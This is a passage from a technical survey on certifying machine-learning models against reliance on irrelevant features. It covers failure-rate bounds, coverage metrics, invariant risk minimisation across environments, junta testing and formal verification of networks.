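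Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, turned this remark into theorems. In their model, each class turns up in the sample at its own unknown rate, and the rates can follow any distribution. They prove that an upper confidence limit on the number of classes will often be infinite if it keeps its promised reliability whatever the rates are. The probability depends mainly on *ϱ*, the chance that the sample contains a given class. For a 95% limit, the probability of an infinite answer is at least about

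1 − *ϱ*/(2√(1 − *ϱ*)) − 0.05.

If the sample includes half the classes, any valid upper limit on the number of classes is infinite at least 60% of the time. When the sample includes nearly all the classes, the formula no longer requires an infinite limit, but an assessor who doesn't know how many classes exist can't tell when that has happened. The theorem is therefore a little weaker than the common summary that no useful upper limit exists. An assessor could get a finite limit by assuming that no feature is rarer than some threshold, but the data can't confirm that assumption.

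Mao and Lindsay's example from genetics shows how different the two questions are. A sample of about 2,600 gene fragments from tomato flowers contained 1,825 different genes, most of which appeared only once. *Asymptotic normality of a nonparametric estimator of sample coverage* (2009) puts the chance that the next fragment belongs to a new gene between 54% and 58%, with 95% confidence. Mao and Lindsay's figures imply a lower limit of about 4,400 for the total number of genes, and one of their estimates of a lower bound is 7,392.

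The assessors with 200 findings can also estimate a lower bound on the number of undiscovered features. If 12 features appeared once and, say, 8 appeared twice, a standard formula gives 12²/(2 × 8) = 9. This is evidence that their list is incomplete, but they can't use the same data to show that it is nearly complete.

### Whether the assumptions hold

The operational distribution rarely stays fixed. An airline adds an airport, a supplier changes the camera, or winter arrives after a summer of tests. Such changes can make a feature common that was almost absent from the old data, so the bound applies only to the old conditions unless someone can establish a limit on how much the frequencies have changed.

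Independence is often harder to justify. If the runway team takes 2,000 images from 20 approaches, the 100 images from each approach share the same weather, camera and runway, so the sample may contain little more information than 20 separate tests. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated that when an assessor has some doubt about independence, worst-case confidence in the system first rises as failure-free results accumulate, then falls and eventually approaches zero. A good system would be expected to produce a very long run without failures, but a bad system could also produce one during a long stretch of easy conditions. The smaller the doubt, the longer the usual calculation remains a good approximation.

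The level of detail in failure records also matters. Salako and Muhammad considered a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose it fails once after a long clean run. If the records don't show which kind of failure occurred, further clean operation can appear to restore 95% confidence. If they do, a sufficiently cautious assessor may never regain that confidence, because the assessor could have believed that a good monitor almost never makes that particular error, so a single case is strong evidence against this one. Leaving out the kind of failure can therefore make a supposedly conservative analysis too optimistic.

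An outside certifier may struggle to obtain a fair sample. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, note that guaranteeing fresh, independent samples from the real world is very difficult. Synthetic data is easier to sample fairly, but evaluations are rarely meant to measure how a model does on synthetic data. They also designed protocols that let a certifier check a developer's claim about an average score while evaluating few outputs directly. To confirm the average within a gap *g*, the certifier evaluates on the order of 1/*g* outputs. It still has to collect about 1/*g*² real samples, unless the score is close to 0 or 100%. For a gap of one percentage point, that means roughly 100 evaluations and 10,000 samples, up to constant factors.

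The Good-Turing estimate needs a further assumption when findings come from a search. It gives the chance that the same search will find something new, which may be very different from the chance that a new feature will turn up in use. *NOVA* states that, for programs that generate candidates, the estimate applies only to the current generator. If a language model keeps proposing gender, accent and formal wording, the number of features found only once will soon drop to zero. The estimate will then be near zero too, even if the tested model relies heavily on a camera tint that the search can't describe. Assessors can avoid this problem by investigating failures in random operational data, but this yields findings slowly.

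Finally, a failure rate counts every failure equally. The expected harm per use is

Σ *pᵢhᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the frequency of a kind of failure and *hᵢ* is the harm it causes. If one fault makes a pilot abandon 1 approach in 1,000 and another causes a crash on 1 in a million, the first dominates the failure rate and the second may dominate the harm. In the chest X-ray example, a detector that looks for the tube may rarely go wrong overall, but it would go wrong on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Assessors can test dangerous conditions more heavily and correct for the changed frequencies, but only for conditions they have already recognised as dangerous.

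### A low failure rate does not rule out reliance

Random testing, even when perfectly conducted, detects reliance on a feature only if that reliance causes wrong answers often enough under the test conditions. Geirhos and colleagues' network, which told stars from moons by location, would make no errors on a million random pictures with the usual layout. The bound on its error rate would be 3 in a million, even though the network ignored shape entirely.

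For some purposes this is acceptable. If the conditions will not change and the certifier cares only about errors, reliance that never causes an error does no harm. The trouble comes when a certificate for one set of conditions turns into a general statement about the model. If their assumptions hold, the examples above support these sentences:

| Evidence | Supported claim |
|---|---|
| 300,000 random approaches without a failure | "With 95% confidence, the detector fails on at most 1 in 100,000 approaches under the tested conditions." |
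| 2,000 random base images, no invariance failure | "With 95% confidence, at most 0.15% of operational images would fail our tests of these twelve attributes." |
| 200 findings, 12 features found once | "We estimate a 6% chance that this search's next finding will be new." |

More sampling can't turn any of these claims into "relies on nothing irrelevant." The 3/*n* bound shrinks with every clean test but never reaches zero, and one pair of inputs is enough to refute a claim of no reliance. Littlewood and Strigini similarly distinguish a bound on ordinary software's failure rate from the probability that the program is perfect. Evidence that developers avoided bugs, removed them or proved their absence supports the latter. To exclude reliance, a certifier needs evidence of that kind, such as a proof that the output can't depend on the feature or a design that keeps the feature from reaching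 the model.

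## Coverage arguments: can a finite set of tests stand for the rest

Random tests reach rare inputs slowly, so assessors often choose tests deliberately and spread them over the ways inputs can differ. Coverage measures how much of a defined space the tests have reached. If the tests have reached all of it, assessors may argue that they stand for the untested inputs. The space can consist of combinations of listed attributes, states inside the network, or environments that supply the data, such as hospitals, cameras or airports.

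### Combinations of listed attributes

The runway detector's twelve attributes, each present or absent, can combine in 4,096 ways. Pairwise testing needs far fewer tests, because a fault that depends on two attributes should appear in any test that contains the values that trigger it. Each pair of attributes must occur in all four combinations: both absent, both present, and each present without the other. Twelve attributes form 66 pairs, so the tests must cover 66 × 4 = 264 two-attribute combinations.

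Each test covers 66 of these, and seven well-chosen tests can cover all 264. In one such design, the first test includes none of the attributes, and each attribute appears in its own set of four of the other six tests. There are 15 such sets, enough for twelve attributes. Any two attributes are both absent from the first test. Because their sets differ but are the same size, each attribute also appears in some test without the other. The two appear together at least once because any two sets of four out of six must overlap.

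By comparison, adding one attribute at a time to a clean photograph gives 13 combinations, which cover 198 of the 264 pairs. The 66 they miss are those in which both attributes are present, including rain at dusk.

Some faults appear only when three attributes take particular values together. Twelve two-valued attributes have 1,760 three-way combinations of values, and each test covers 220 of them, so seven tests can cover at most 1,540. Assessors can require tests to cover every combination of values for each group of *k* attributes, which is called k-way testing, but the number of tests needed grows quickly with *k*.

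Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, turned this idea into a measure for self-driving data. Experts choose criteria such as weather, and sort each picture into a category under each criterion. In its simplest form, the measure is

k-projection coverage = (combinations of *k* categories in the data) / (possible combinations of *k* categories).

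Experts can also give important categories more weight, so that a combination counts in full only when the data contain several examples of it. With 20 criteria of three categories each, there are about 3.5 billion complete combinations but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples (the paper gives 10,260 triples, apparently by mistake).

In a demonstration, Cheng and colleagues used six criteria, including the weather, the number of lanes and whether a vehicle was ahead. They started with five randomly captured pictures, and their program generated six more to cover the missing pairs of values from different criteria. The eleven pictures contain all 69 possible pairs, but at most 11 of the 72 possible combinations of all six criteria.

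Suppose the runway assessors test all 4,096 combinations of the twelve attributes, but only with cameras that leave no tint in the ninth column. They cover 100% of the pairs, triples and complete combinations. If someone then adds the tint as a thirteenth attribute, the same tests cover half of the 8,192 complete combinations. Pairwise coverage falls only to 92% (288 of 312 pairs), even though no test included a tinted picture.

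The tint can't affect the coverage figure until someone lists it. Cheng and colleagues define two pictures as equivalent if they fall into the same categories, so two photographs of a worn runway in rain at dusk count as equivalent whatever else differs. They describe the experts' criteria as "(incomplete)". Requiring more pictures per combination might bring in a tinted one by chance if the pictures come from ordinary use, but then the evidence comes from random sampling.

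### States inside the network

In conventional software, structural coverage can reveal a branch that nobody thought to test. Neuron coverage, which *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced, is an attempt to do the same for neural networks:

neuron coverage = (neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold) / (all neurons).

In the best case, one neuron in the runway detector would respond only to the tint. If no test picture had the tint, that neuron would stay inactive and the report would list it. An engineer who had not thought of the tint could then look for pictures that activate the neuron.

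But a neuron can respond to several features. Suppose one computes

activation = max(0, edge contrast + tint − 0.5).

A runway edge with a contrast of 0.8 activates this neuron, so with a threshold of zero the neuron counts as covered even if no test contains the tint. There can also be too many inactive neurons to investigate. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 standard test images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

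The neuron coverage figure depends heavily on the network and the activation threshold. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) counts any positive activation, which is much easier to achieve than a higher threshold. According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), 25 random inputs can reach nearly 100% neuron coverage, and testers can still find misbehaviour after coverage is complete.

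Researchers have proposed several finer measures:

- k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range of activations in training into sections and counts the sections that the tests reach.
- Boundary coverage counts neurons that the tests push outside that range.
- Surprise coverage compares the network's internal activity on each test with its activity on the training data.
- *Testing Deep Neural Networks* adapts modified condition/decision coverage, which DO-178C requires for conventional code, as Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) note in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*. Its tests must show that individual neurons in one layer affect neurons in the next.

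These measures have a poor record as evidence that testing is adequate. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of many sets of test inputs with the number of faults each set revealed. One version of surprise coverage had no significant correlation with faults in any dataset or network. The paper concluded that coverage metrics are "not a good indicator of fault detection".

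Yuan and colleagues tried to fix the design in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021). Their measure, NLC, avoids thresholds and accounts for how the neurons in a layer vary together. They reported that NLC correlated with a test set's diversity and ability to reveal faults.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its activations. If two tests produce activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests, with activations of +5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5, so more testing has reduced the coverage. Yuan and colleagues had proposed updating NLC only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. The final value is 62.5 if the smaller activations come first and 100 if they come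 last. In experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't tell when they have done enough.

Kim and colleagues also question the evidence for NLC, because Yuan and colleagues assumed that a more diverse set of tests should score higher. But Kim and colleagues agree that the measure can help a program generate tests, which is the strongest argument for internal coverage in general. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers and describes how such programs work. They alter existing inputs, keep the versions that increase coverage, and alter those again. Developers can also use coverage to choose which inputs are worth labelling. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that reports six coverage measures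 and applies it to TaxiNet, a network for taxiing aircraft.

An error found this way is real, however weak the link between coverage and errors. But when the search finds nothing, high coverage is reassuring only if it goes with few remaining errors. Guo and colleagues still list the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

Kim and colleagues describe a newer measure, input domain coverage, which uses a network to compress each input into a few learned features and then applies combinatorial testing to those features. It doesn't rely on neurons or a handwritten list, and it correlates strongly with fault detection. It could include a feature that nobody has named, but the compression may discard a subtle feature, such as a faint camera tint, before testing begins.

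### Why several environments help

Data from several environments can reveal that a network relies on a feature nobody has named or measured. Suppose a network decides whether a photograph shows a runway. The photograph's tint indicates the right answer 90% of the time at airport A but only 60% of the time at airport B, while the runway's shape is equally informative at both. A network that relies on the tint will do worse at B, and an assessor can see this knowing only which airport each picture came from. In the pneumonia study, researchers also saw accuracy fall at another hospital before knowing which parts of the X-ray were responsible.

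Some training methods, such as invariant risk minimisation (IRM), use the same idea. IRM looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. It should reject a feature if the best way to use it changes between environments.

The division into environments is essential. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that without it, or some other extra information or assumption, no method can tell stable features from spurious ones. Their example has a yes-or-no label and two yes-or-no features, *x*₁ and *x*₂. In the pooled data, *x*₁ matches the label 75% of the time and *x*₂ matches it 85% of the time. At least two explanations fit:

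| Explanation | Feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ is stable | *x*₁ | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| | *x*₂ | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| *x*₂ is stable | *x*₁ | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| | *x*₂ | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Both explanations produce the same pooled data, including how often both features are correct (63.75% of the time). More pooled data can't show which explanation is right, but anyone who knows which environment each example came from can see which feature is stable.

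Lin and colleagues tested this with coloured handwritten digits. EIIL, the method from the UrbanCars experiments that infers the groups, reached 67.2% accuracy when the digit's shape was the stable feature and 17.8% when its colour was. IRM, which was given the true environments, reached 66.4% and 84.7% in the same two cases.

A record such as the time or place of each photograph can supply the missing information. The method that Lin and colleagues propose uses such a record to divide the data, and it needs two conditions to find the stable features:

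- Once the stable features are known, the record must give no further information about the right answer.
- For every spurious feature, the record must allow some division of the data in which that feature's relation to the right answer changes.

They prove that these conditions are sufficient under some further assumptions, and that the method can fail if either does not hold. The second condition rules out any feature that works the same way everywhere. If every airport in the data uses the same model of camera, dividing the data by airport will not reveal the camera's tint.

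Recorded attributes can help even if they don't include the spurious feature. In one experiment, networks had to recognise smiles in photographs where smiling correlated with gender. Lin and colleagues gave their method seven facts about each face other than gender, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. Its worst-case accuracy was 67.3%, against 47.6% for ordinary training. With only one of the seven facts, the method did no better than ordinary training. IRM, which was given the gender labels, reached 75.0%.

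### How many environments it takes

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many environments IRM needs in a simple model. The label *y* is +1 or −1. For a given label, the stable features have the same average in every environment, while the spurious features have an average of *y* × *μₑ*, which depends on the environment *e*. The input is a linear mixture of all the features, and each environment supplies unlimited data. Let *s* be the number of spurious dimensions (independent ways the spurious features can vary) and *E* the number of environments.

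- If *E* > *s*, then under mild conditions IRM uses only the stable features.
- If *E* ≤ *s* and the averages *μₑ* are linearly independent, some rule meets IRM's requirement while using spurious features. It also predicts better in the training environments than the stable rule does, so IRM prefers it.

Spurious features can pass an invariance test in combination even if each would fail alone. Suppose that when there is a runway, tint averages 1 and glare averages 3 at airport A, while at airport B they average 2 and 1. The signs reverse when there is no runway, and the random variation is the same everywhere. Each feature changes between the airports, but the combination 2 × tint + glare averages 5 at both, so a detector that used it would look stable. At a third airport, where both features average 1, the combination averages 3, so a test there would show that the detector is not stable.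 No nonzero combination of the two features has the same average at all three airports.

In general, a combination with *s* adjustable weights escapes detection if those weights satisfy one equation for each environment. In simulations with two features, *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) similarly reports cases where two rival sets of features appeared stable across two environments, but only one still did after a third environment was added.

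Later researchers reduced the number of environments by using more of the data or making stronger assumptions. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, need only two. They compare how the inputs vary in each environment, using

Σ₁ − Σ₂ = (*σ*₁² − *σ*₂²) *BB*ᵀ,

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices for inputs with the same label, *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² are the variances of the spurious features, and *B* describes how those features enter the input. The contribution of the stable features is the same in both environments, so it cancels. Everything left is spurious. This works because the model gives all spurious features in an environment the same variance, so a single difference exposes every one of them.

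*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) lets the covariances differ more freely but assumes that each contains some randomness. It removes spurious dimensions in rounds, each with new environments. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) uses the averages for each class when there are more than two classes. The table compares the results for 1,000 spurious dimensions, assuming linear mixing and unlimited data.

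| Result | Main added condition | Environments needed | What a certifier could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Averages vary in enough independent ways | 1,001 | The number of environments, but not of spurious dimensions |
| Wang and Balasubramaniam | Ten classes | About 101 | The number of classes, and whether their averages vary separately |
| Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues | Covariances vary partly at random | Grows with log 1,000 | Whether the environments were chosen independently |
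| Wang and colleagues | All spurious variances change together | 2 | Whether covariances differ, but not whether every spurious feature contributes |

Wang and colleagues also applied their two-environment method to the internal features of trained networks. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.9% to 82.5% on photographs of birds. However, they defined the environments by the known shortcut, land or water in the background, so the result provides little evidence about features that nobody has named.

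Having many similar environments is not much help. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, studied a linear model in which environments differ only in how the spurious features follow the label. With *k* stable dimensions, the data needed from each environment are proportional to

*k* × *s* / (*E* × *γ*²),

where *γ* measures how much the environments differ. Halving the difference quadruples the amount of data. If the spurious features follow the label in the same way everywhere, no amount of data is enough. The formula also assumes that the differences affect every spurious direction, which again takes at least *s* + 1 environments.

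Zhou and colleagues suggest a way for a certifier to check how varied the environments are. The certifier calculates the correlation between each feature inside the network and the label in each environment, subtracts the lowest value from the highest, and takes the median of these ranges across features. A higher median indicates more varied environments. In their tests on bird photographs, the median rose from 0.22 to 0.42 when they weakened the bias in the training data, and worst-group accuracy rose from 74% to 86%. A low median is a good reason to collect data from more varied places, but a high median is less informative because some features' correlations with the label may still not vary at all.

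They also argue that finding the stable features may be hard even with suitable environments. If a certain computing problem is as hard as they assume, then in some cases the data determine the stable features but no practical algorithm can find them.

Some methods check a model that is already trained. One, by Vlontzos and colleagues, needs at least three sites, and the sites must differ from a reference site by unequal amounts. If one site's spurious features are shifted up by 1 and another's down by 1, the method detects nothing. When the shifts are small compared with the ordinary variation within a site, halving them reduces the signal to about a sixteenth. A certifier can estimate these shifts for any recorded feature.

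These guarantees mostly depend on linear models, and a photograph is not a linear mixture of runway and tint. For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some rule almost always matches the stable one in the training environments but relies on spurious features in environments that are different enough. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and environments that differ moderately from the training ones, the two rules disagree on at most about 3 in 100 trillion training inputs. The proof does not show that training would find such a rule, but testing in the training environments could not rule it out.

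A certifier can still usefully ask the developer to record the camera, airport and date of every image, keep some airports out of training, and report results for each one separately. If the detector fails at a new airport, the test has revealed a problem without anyone having to list the responsible attribute in advance. But if the detector succeeds at all 20 airports in the data, the certifier can't tell whether 20 is enough, because nobody knows how many spurious dimensions the photographs have.

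### What full coverage assumes

In each of these approaches, somebody decides which differences between inputs count. Experts choose the attributes and their categories, researchers choose the neurons and thresholds, and developers choose the airports. Full coverage means the tests have reached every part of the space these people chose. Although the set of airports is still a choice, testing across environments is the most useful of the three approaches for finding unlisted features, because a new airport brings in differences that nobody selected.

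Most inputs in each part of the space remain untested. If *c*(*x*) is the part that contains input *x*, the assessors need a premise like this:

if *c*(*x*) = *c*(*x′*) and the model passes on *x*, then it also passes on *x′*.

For the grid of twelve attributes, this premise means that no unlisted feature can turn a pass into a failure, which is what the assessors were trying to establish.

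## Testing or proving independence from everything except permitted inputs

Assessors can list what may affect a model's output, then vary or exclude everything else, instead of listing what should not affect it. For the runway detector, the permitted content might be the runway's position and shape in the picture. Everything else then includes haze, vehicles and camera tints, whether or not anybody has thought of them. In the ten-digit world, varying every digit except *x*₁ in all combinations leaves only the four clean models, whereas the tests of four listed digits left 2^64 models.

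### Redrawing everything else

Write an input as (*p*, *r*), where *p* is the permitted content and *r* is the rest. The test has four steps:

1. Draw an input (*p*, *r*) from a generator, such as a flight simulator with random settings.
2. Keep *p* and draw a new *r′*.
3. Run the model on both inputs, and count a change if the outputs differ by more than the tolerance.
4. Repeat for many pairs.

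This estimates the change rate,

*q* = Pr[*F*(*p*, *r*) ≠ *F*(*p*, *r′*)].

If 3,000 redrawn pairs show no change, the rule of three bounds *q* at about 0.1% with 95% confidence, for the generator used.

The test changes all of *r* at once, so it can find reliance on combinations. The detector that loses the runway only in rain at dusk passed when assessors changed one attribute at a time. If rain and dusk each appear independently in 10% of the generated pictures, 1% of pictures have both. The change rate is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, so the assessors can expect about 59 changes in 3,000 pairs.

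A low change rate *q* also shows that the model closely resembles a rule that uses only permitted content. One such rule takes only *p* and returns the model's most common answer for that *p*. If the model departs from that answer in some share of redraws, two redraws will disagree at least that often. The rule therefore disagrees with the model on at most a share *q* of the generated inputs. Blais (2009), in *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally*, proves a result of this kind for functions of separate variables and calls *q* the influence of the redrawn variables.

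After 3,000 pairs with no failures, the assessors can say with 95% confidence that the model matches some rule based only on permitted content for at least 99.9% of generated inputs. It may be a bad rule, so the assessors still need accuracy results.

### The total-effect index

Engineers who study simulations have long used a closely related measure, the total-effect index. For the redrawn part *r*, it is

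*T* = (average variance of the output once *p* is known) / (total variance of the output).

mogp-emulator's *Definition of Term* explains it for a single input as the share of uncertainty in the output that would remain, on average, if we knew all the other inputs. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) credits the index to Homma and Saltelli. The word "total" matters because the index includes effects that appear only in combination, as *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) shows by writing it as a sum over every group of inputs that includes at least one of those under study. In the rain-and-dusk example, rain alone accounts for about 9% of the variance and dusk alone for another 9%. The other 82% comes from the combination.

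Analysts can estimate the index from the same redrawn pairs. *Saltelli Algorithm* gives a formula from Jansen that takes half the average squared difference between the two outputs. For a yes-or-no output coded as 1 or 0, the squared difference is 1 when the answer changes and 0 otherwise. With *V* for the total variance, this gives

*q* = 2 × *V* × *T*.

If a model outputs yes for half of its inputs, *V* is 0.25, and a change rate *q* of at most 0.1% limits *T* to 0.2%. If it outputs yes for only 1% of inputs, *V* is 0.0099, and the same bound on *q* allows *T* to be as high as 5%. A detector of rare events can therefore have a low change rate and still rely a fair amount on irrelevant content, so assessors should report both *q* and *T*.

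### What the generator has to supply

The test assumes that assessors can hold the permitted content fixed while changing everything else. They can't do this by freezing some of a photograph's pixels, because the pixels that show the runway's shape also show its paint, the light and the camera's tint. A simulator makes this easier because it has separate settings for runway geometry, weather, terrain and traffic. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a set of slides from Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) similarly asks whether engineers could judge the completeness of training data in "scenario space" instead of "pixel space".

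The permitted content may also be correlated with the rest of the input. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) calls the redrawing procedure "pick-freeze" and describes the need for independent inputs as a major limitation of measures like the total-effect index. In the ten-digit world, suppose *x*₆ equals *x*₁ in all the data, and a model copies *x*₆. If the assessors redraw the other digits as they occur in the data, *x*₆ stays equal to *x*₁, and the model passes every time. If they redraw *x*₆ by tossing a coin, the output changes in half the pairs. A generator that imitates real data can therefore preserve the correlation that created the shortcut. Breaking all correlations will expose the shortcut, but may also produce impossible pictures, where the model's behaviour may not matter.

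The generator must also produce the unlisted features. If every picture comes from X-Plane, both pictures in every pair share its rendering style, so the test can't detect reliance on that style. The generator may also produce a feature too rarely. If a tint that always causes a failure appears in 1 picture in 10,000, then 3,000 pairs have a 55% chance of showing no change.

Assessors testing for independence don't have to match how often features occur in real data, so they could add random tints to half the pictures. But somebody would have to think of tints, or build a generator varied enough to produce them anyway. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) applies total-effect indices to image networks by varying a set of named image alterations. This measures combinations of the listed alterations well, but anything outside the list stays fixed.

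### Junta testing

When inputs are separate variables, testers can check for reliance on unlisted ones surprisingly cheaply. A function is a *k*-junta if it depends on at most *k* of its variables. Blais designed a test that accepts every *k*-junta and rejects, at least two-thirds of the time, any function that is *ε*-far from one, meaning that every *k*-junta disagrees with it on at least a share *ε* of inputs. The number of times the tester must run the function grows in proportion to

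*k*/*ε* + *k* log *k*.

The total number of variables does not appear in the formula. The test works like this:

1. Sort the variables at random into a large number of groups.
2. Draw two random inputs, and run the function on one of them before and after replacing all its variables with those of the other.
3. If the output changes, find a group responsible by switching half of the groups, then half of those, and so on.
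4. Set that group aside, so that later replacements leave it alone, and continue.
5. Reject the function if more than *k* groups turn out to matter. Otherwise accept it after 12(*k* + 1)/*ε* rounds.

For *k* = 1 and *ε* = 1%, the test takes 2,400 rounds and at most about 5,000 runs of the function, including the searches. Both figures are the same for ten variables as for ten million, because each round replaces all the remaining irrelevant variables together. Running the whole test three times independently reduces the chance of accepting a function that is far from a junta to at most 1 in 27.

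Blais's guarantee requires the variables to be independent, but later work relaxed this. Zhang (2019), in *Near-Linear Regimes for One-Sided Distribution-Free Junta Testing*, gives a test that works for yes-or-no variables with any unknown distribution, and the number of queries it needs still does not depend on the number of variables. Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals*, extend the method to functions of real numbers, but they have to assume that the function's values are bounded. Otherwise, someone could change a good function enormously inside a region so small that the tester would almost certainly never sample it.

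A trained network is unlikely to be an exact junta, because training rarely sets the weight on an irrelevant input to exactly zero. A certifier would therefore want to accept networks that are close enough. Chen and Patel (2023), in *New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing*, prove that this can take many more runs than testing for an exact junta. No polynomial in *k* and the inverse of the gap between "close" and "far" bounds the number needed. The difficulty comes from not knowing which *k* variables matter. Assessors who have already decided which inputs are permitted can avoid it by estimating the change rate, which is never more than twice the distance to the nearest rule that uses only those inputs.

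None of this carries over to features of a photograph. The variables in a photograph are pixels, and since a runway can appear almost anywhere in the frame, a perfect detector depends on nearly all of them. A junta test would reject that detector as readily as one that relies on a tint. To test features instead, the assessors would need to replace some while keeping the others, but features are functions of the same pixels, so changing one can change others.

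The simulator's settings are proper variables, so a junta test does work on them. The assessors could vary thousands of settings without running more tests, instead of choosing twelve. This would improve on their original suite. It would show which settings the detector relies on, but not whether it relies on something the simulator never varies.

### Proving that an input cannot matter

A proof shows that no change is possible, rather than that none occurred in 3,000 pairs. The property to prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) is that a network's answer for one input stays the same when some values are fixed and the others take any allowed value. Certifying independence requires this to hold for every setting of the permitted inputs.

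The usual method is to propagate bounds through the network. Suppose a neuron computes

activation = max(0, edge contrast + 0.1 × corner brightness − 0.5),

and the detector reports a runway if the activation exceeds 0.2. Corner brightness is irrelevant and ranges from 0 to 1. If the edge contrast is 0.8, the activation lies between 0.3 and 0.4, so the detector reports a runway at any corner brightness. At 0.5 it lies between 0 and 0.1, and the detector never does. At 0.65 it lies between 0.15 and 0.25, and the corner decides the answer.

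The example also shows why a proof of complete independence often fails. If an irrelevant input has any weight, it can usually change the answer in some borderline cases. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) leaves out such cases by checking only inputs for which the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. Assessors could accept this exclusion for some purposes, but they would have to state it in the claim.

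Another approach gives two copies of the network the same permitted inputs but different values for the rest. A solver then searches for a counterexample, which is any case where the copies' answers differ. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, a tool that does this for protected attributes such as race. Failing to find a counterexample is proof only if the solver used an exact description of the network and exhausted every feasible path. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) moves the guarantee into training, so developers don't have to train a network first and then hope it can be verified.

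### Proofs that a program ignores an input

Researchers developed similar proofs for ordinary programs. Urban and Müller (2018), in *An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage*, call an input unused if every result the program can produce is possible for every value of that input. They wanted to catch programs that mistakenly ignore data. In their example, a program is meant to check whether a student has passed English, maths and science, but because of two typing errors, the English and science marks don't affect the result.

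Their analysis may fail to recognise some unused inputs, but it never reports a used input as unused. A certifier needs this guarantee because a mistake can then make a harmless input look suspicious but can't clear one that matters.

*Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis* (Mazzucato, Campion and Urban, 2024) goes further and bounds how much each input can matter. One example is a small landing-alarm program that adds the absolute value of the aircraft's alignment angle to its speed and converts the sum into a risk from 0 to 3. The angle can be −4 (badly aligned) or 1 (well aligned), and the speed can be 1, 2 or 3. Which input matters more depends on the measure. Changing only the angle can move the risk by up to 3 points, compared with 2 for the speed, but changing only the speed can produce three different risk levels, compared with two for the angle.

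The size of the movement is the natural choice for an invariance claim because the pass rule sets its tolerance in the same terms. The analysis may overestimate the movement but never underestimates it. If assessors could use the analysis to show that a nuisance input moves an edge of the box by at most one pixel, they would prove that the detector meets the two-pixel tolerance for that input.

### How large a network can be

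In *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019) adapted this kind of analysis to neural networks that classify tabular data. Their tool, Libra, divides the space of permitted inputs into regions and tries to prove for each region that a sensitive input can't change the answer. The table shows the largest share of the input space that Libra could analyse within 13 hours for networks that predict income from 23 inputs.

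| Hidden neurons | Input space analysed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 56 minutes |
| 12 | 99.1% | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| 20 | 89.3% | over 13 hours |
| 40 | 37.2% | 11 hours 32 minutes |
| 45 | 49.6% | 3 hours 23 minutes |

The figures depend on the settings and the network's shape as well as its size. In another experiment with a different budget, the tool covered 61% of the input space for an 80-neuron network. It did much better on questions about small parts of the input space. For a network with 320 hidden neurons, it could analyse more than 99.9% of a region that made up 0.009% of the space in a few minutes.

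Urban and colleagues also built a credit dataset in which copies of the same applicant differed only in age and always had the same label. Eight networks trained on it still changed their answers with age. For loans above €1,000, the regions where age changed the answer covered a median of about 6.7% of the input space. This estimate may be somewhat high, because the tool measures a box drawn around each region. Balancing the training data therefore does not guarantee independence, even in networks with only 20 hidden neurons.

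Tools have improved since then, but mostly on narrower questions. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven ranked tools and 25 benchmarks, each limited to six hours of computing in total. The networks tested include the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance controllers, which take five numbers as input and have 300 hidden neurons, and VGG-16, an image classifier with more than 100 million weights. But a typical image problem is to determine whether small changes to one picture can alter the answer. Kaulen and colleagues still say that neural network verification "remains an open problem".

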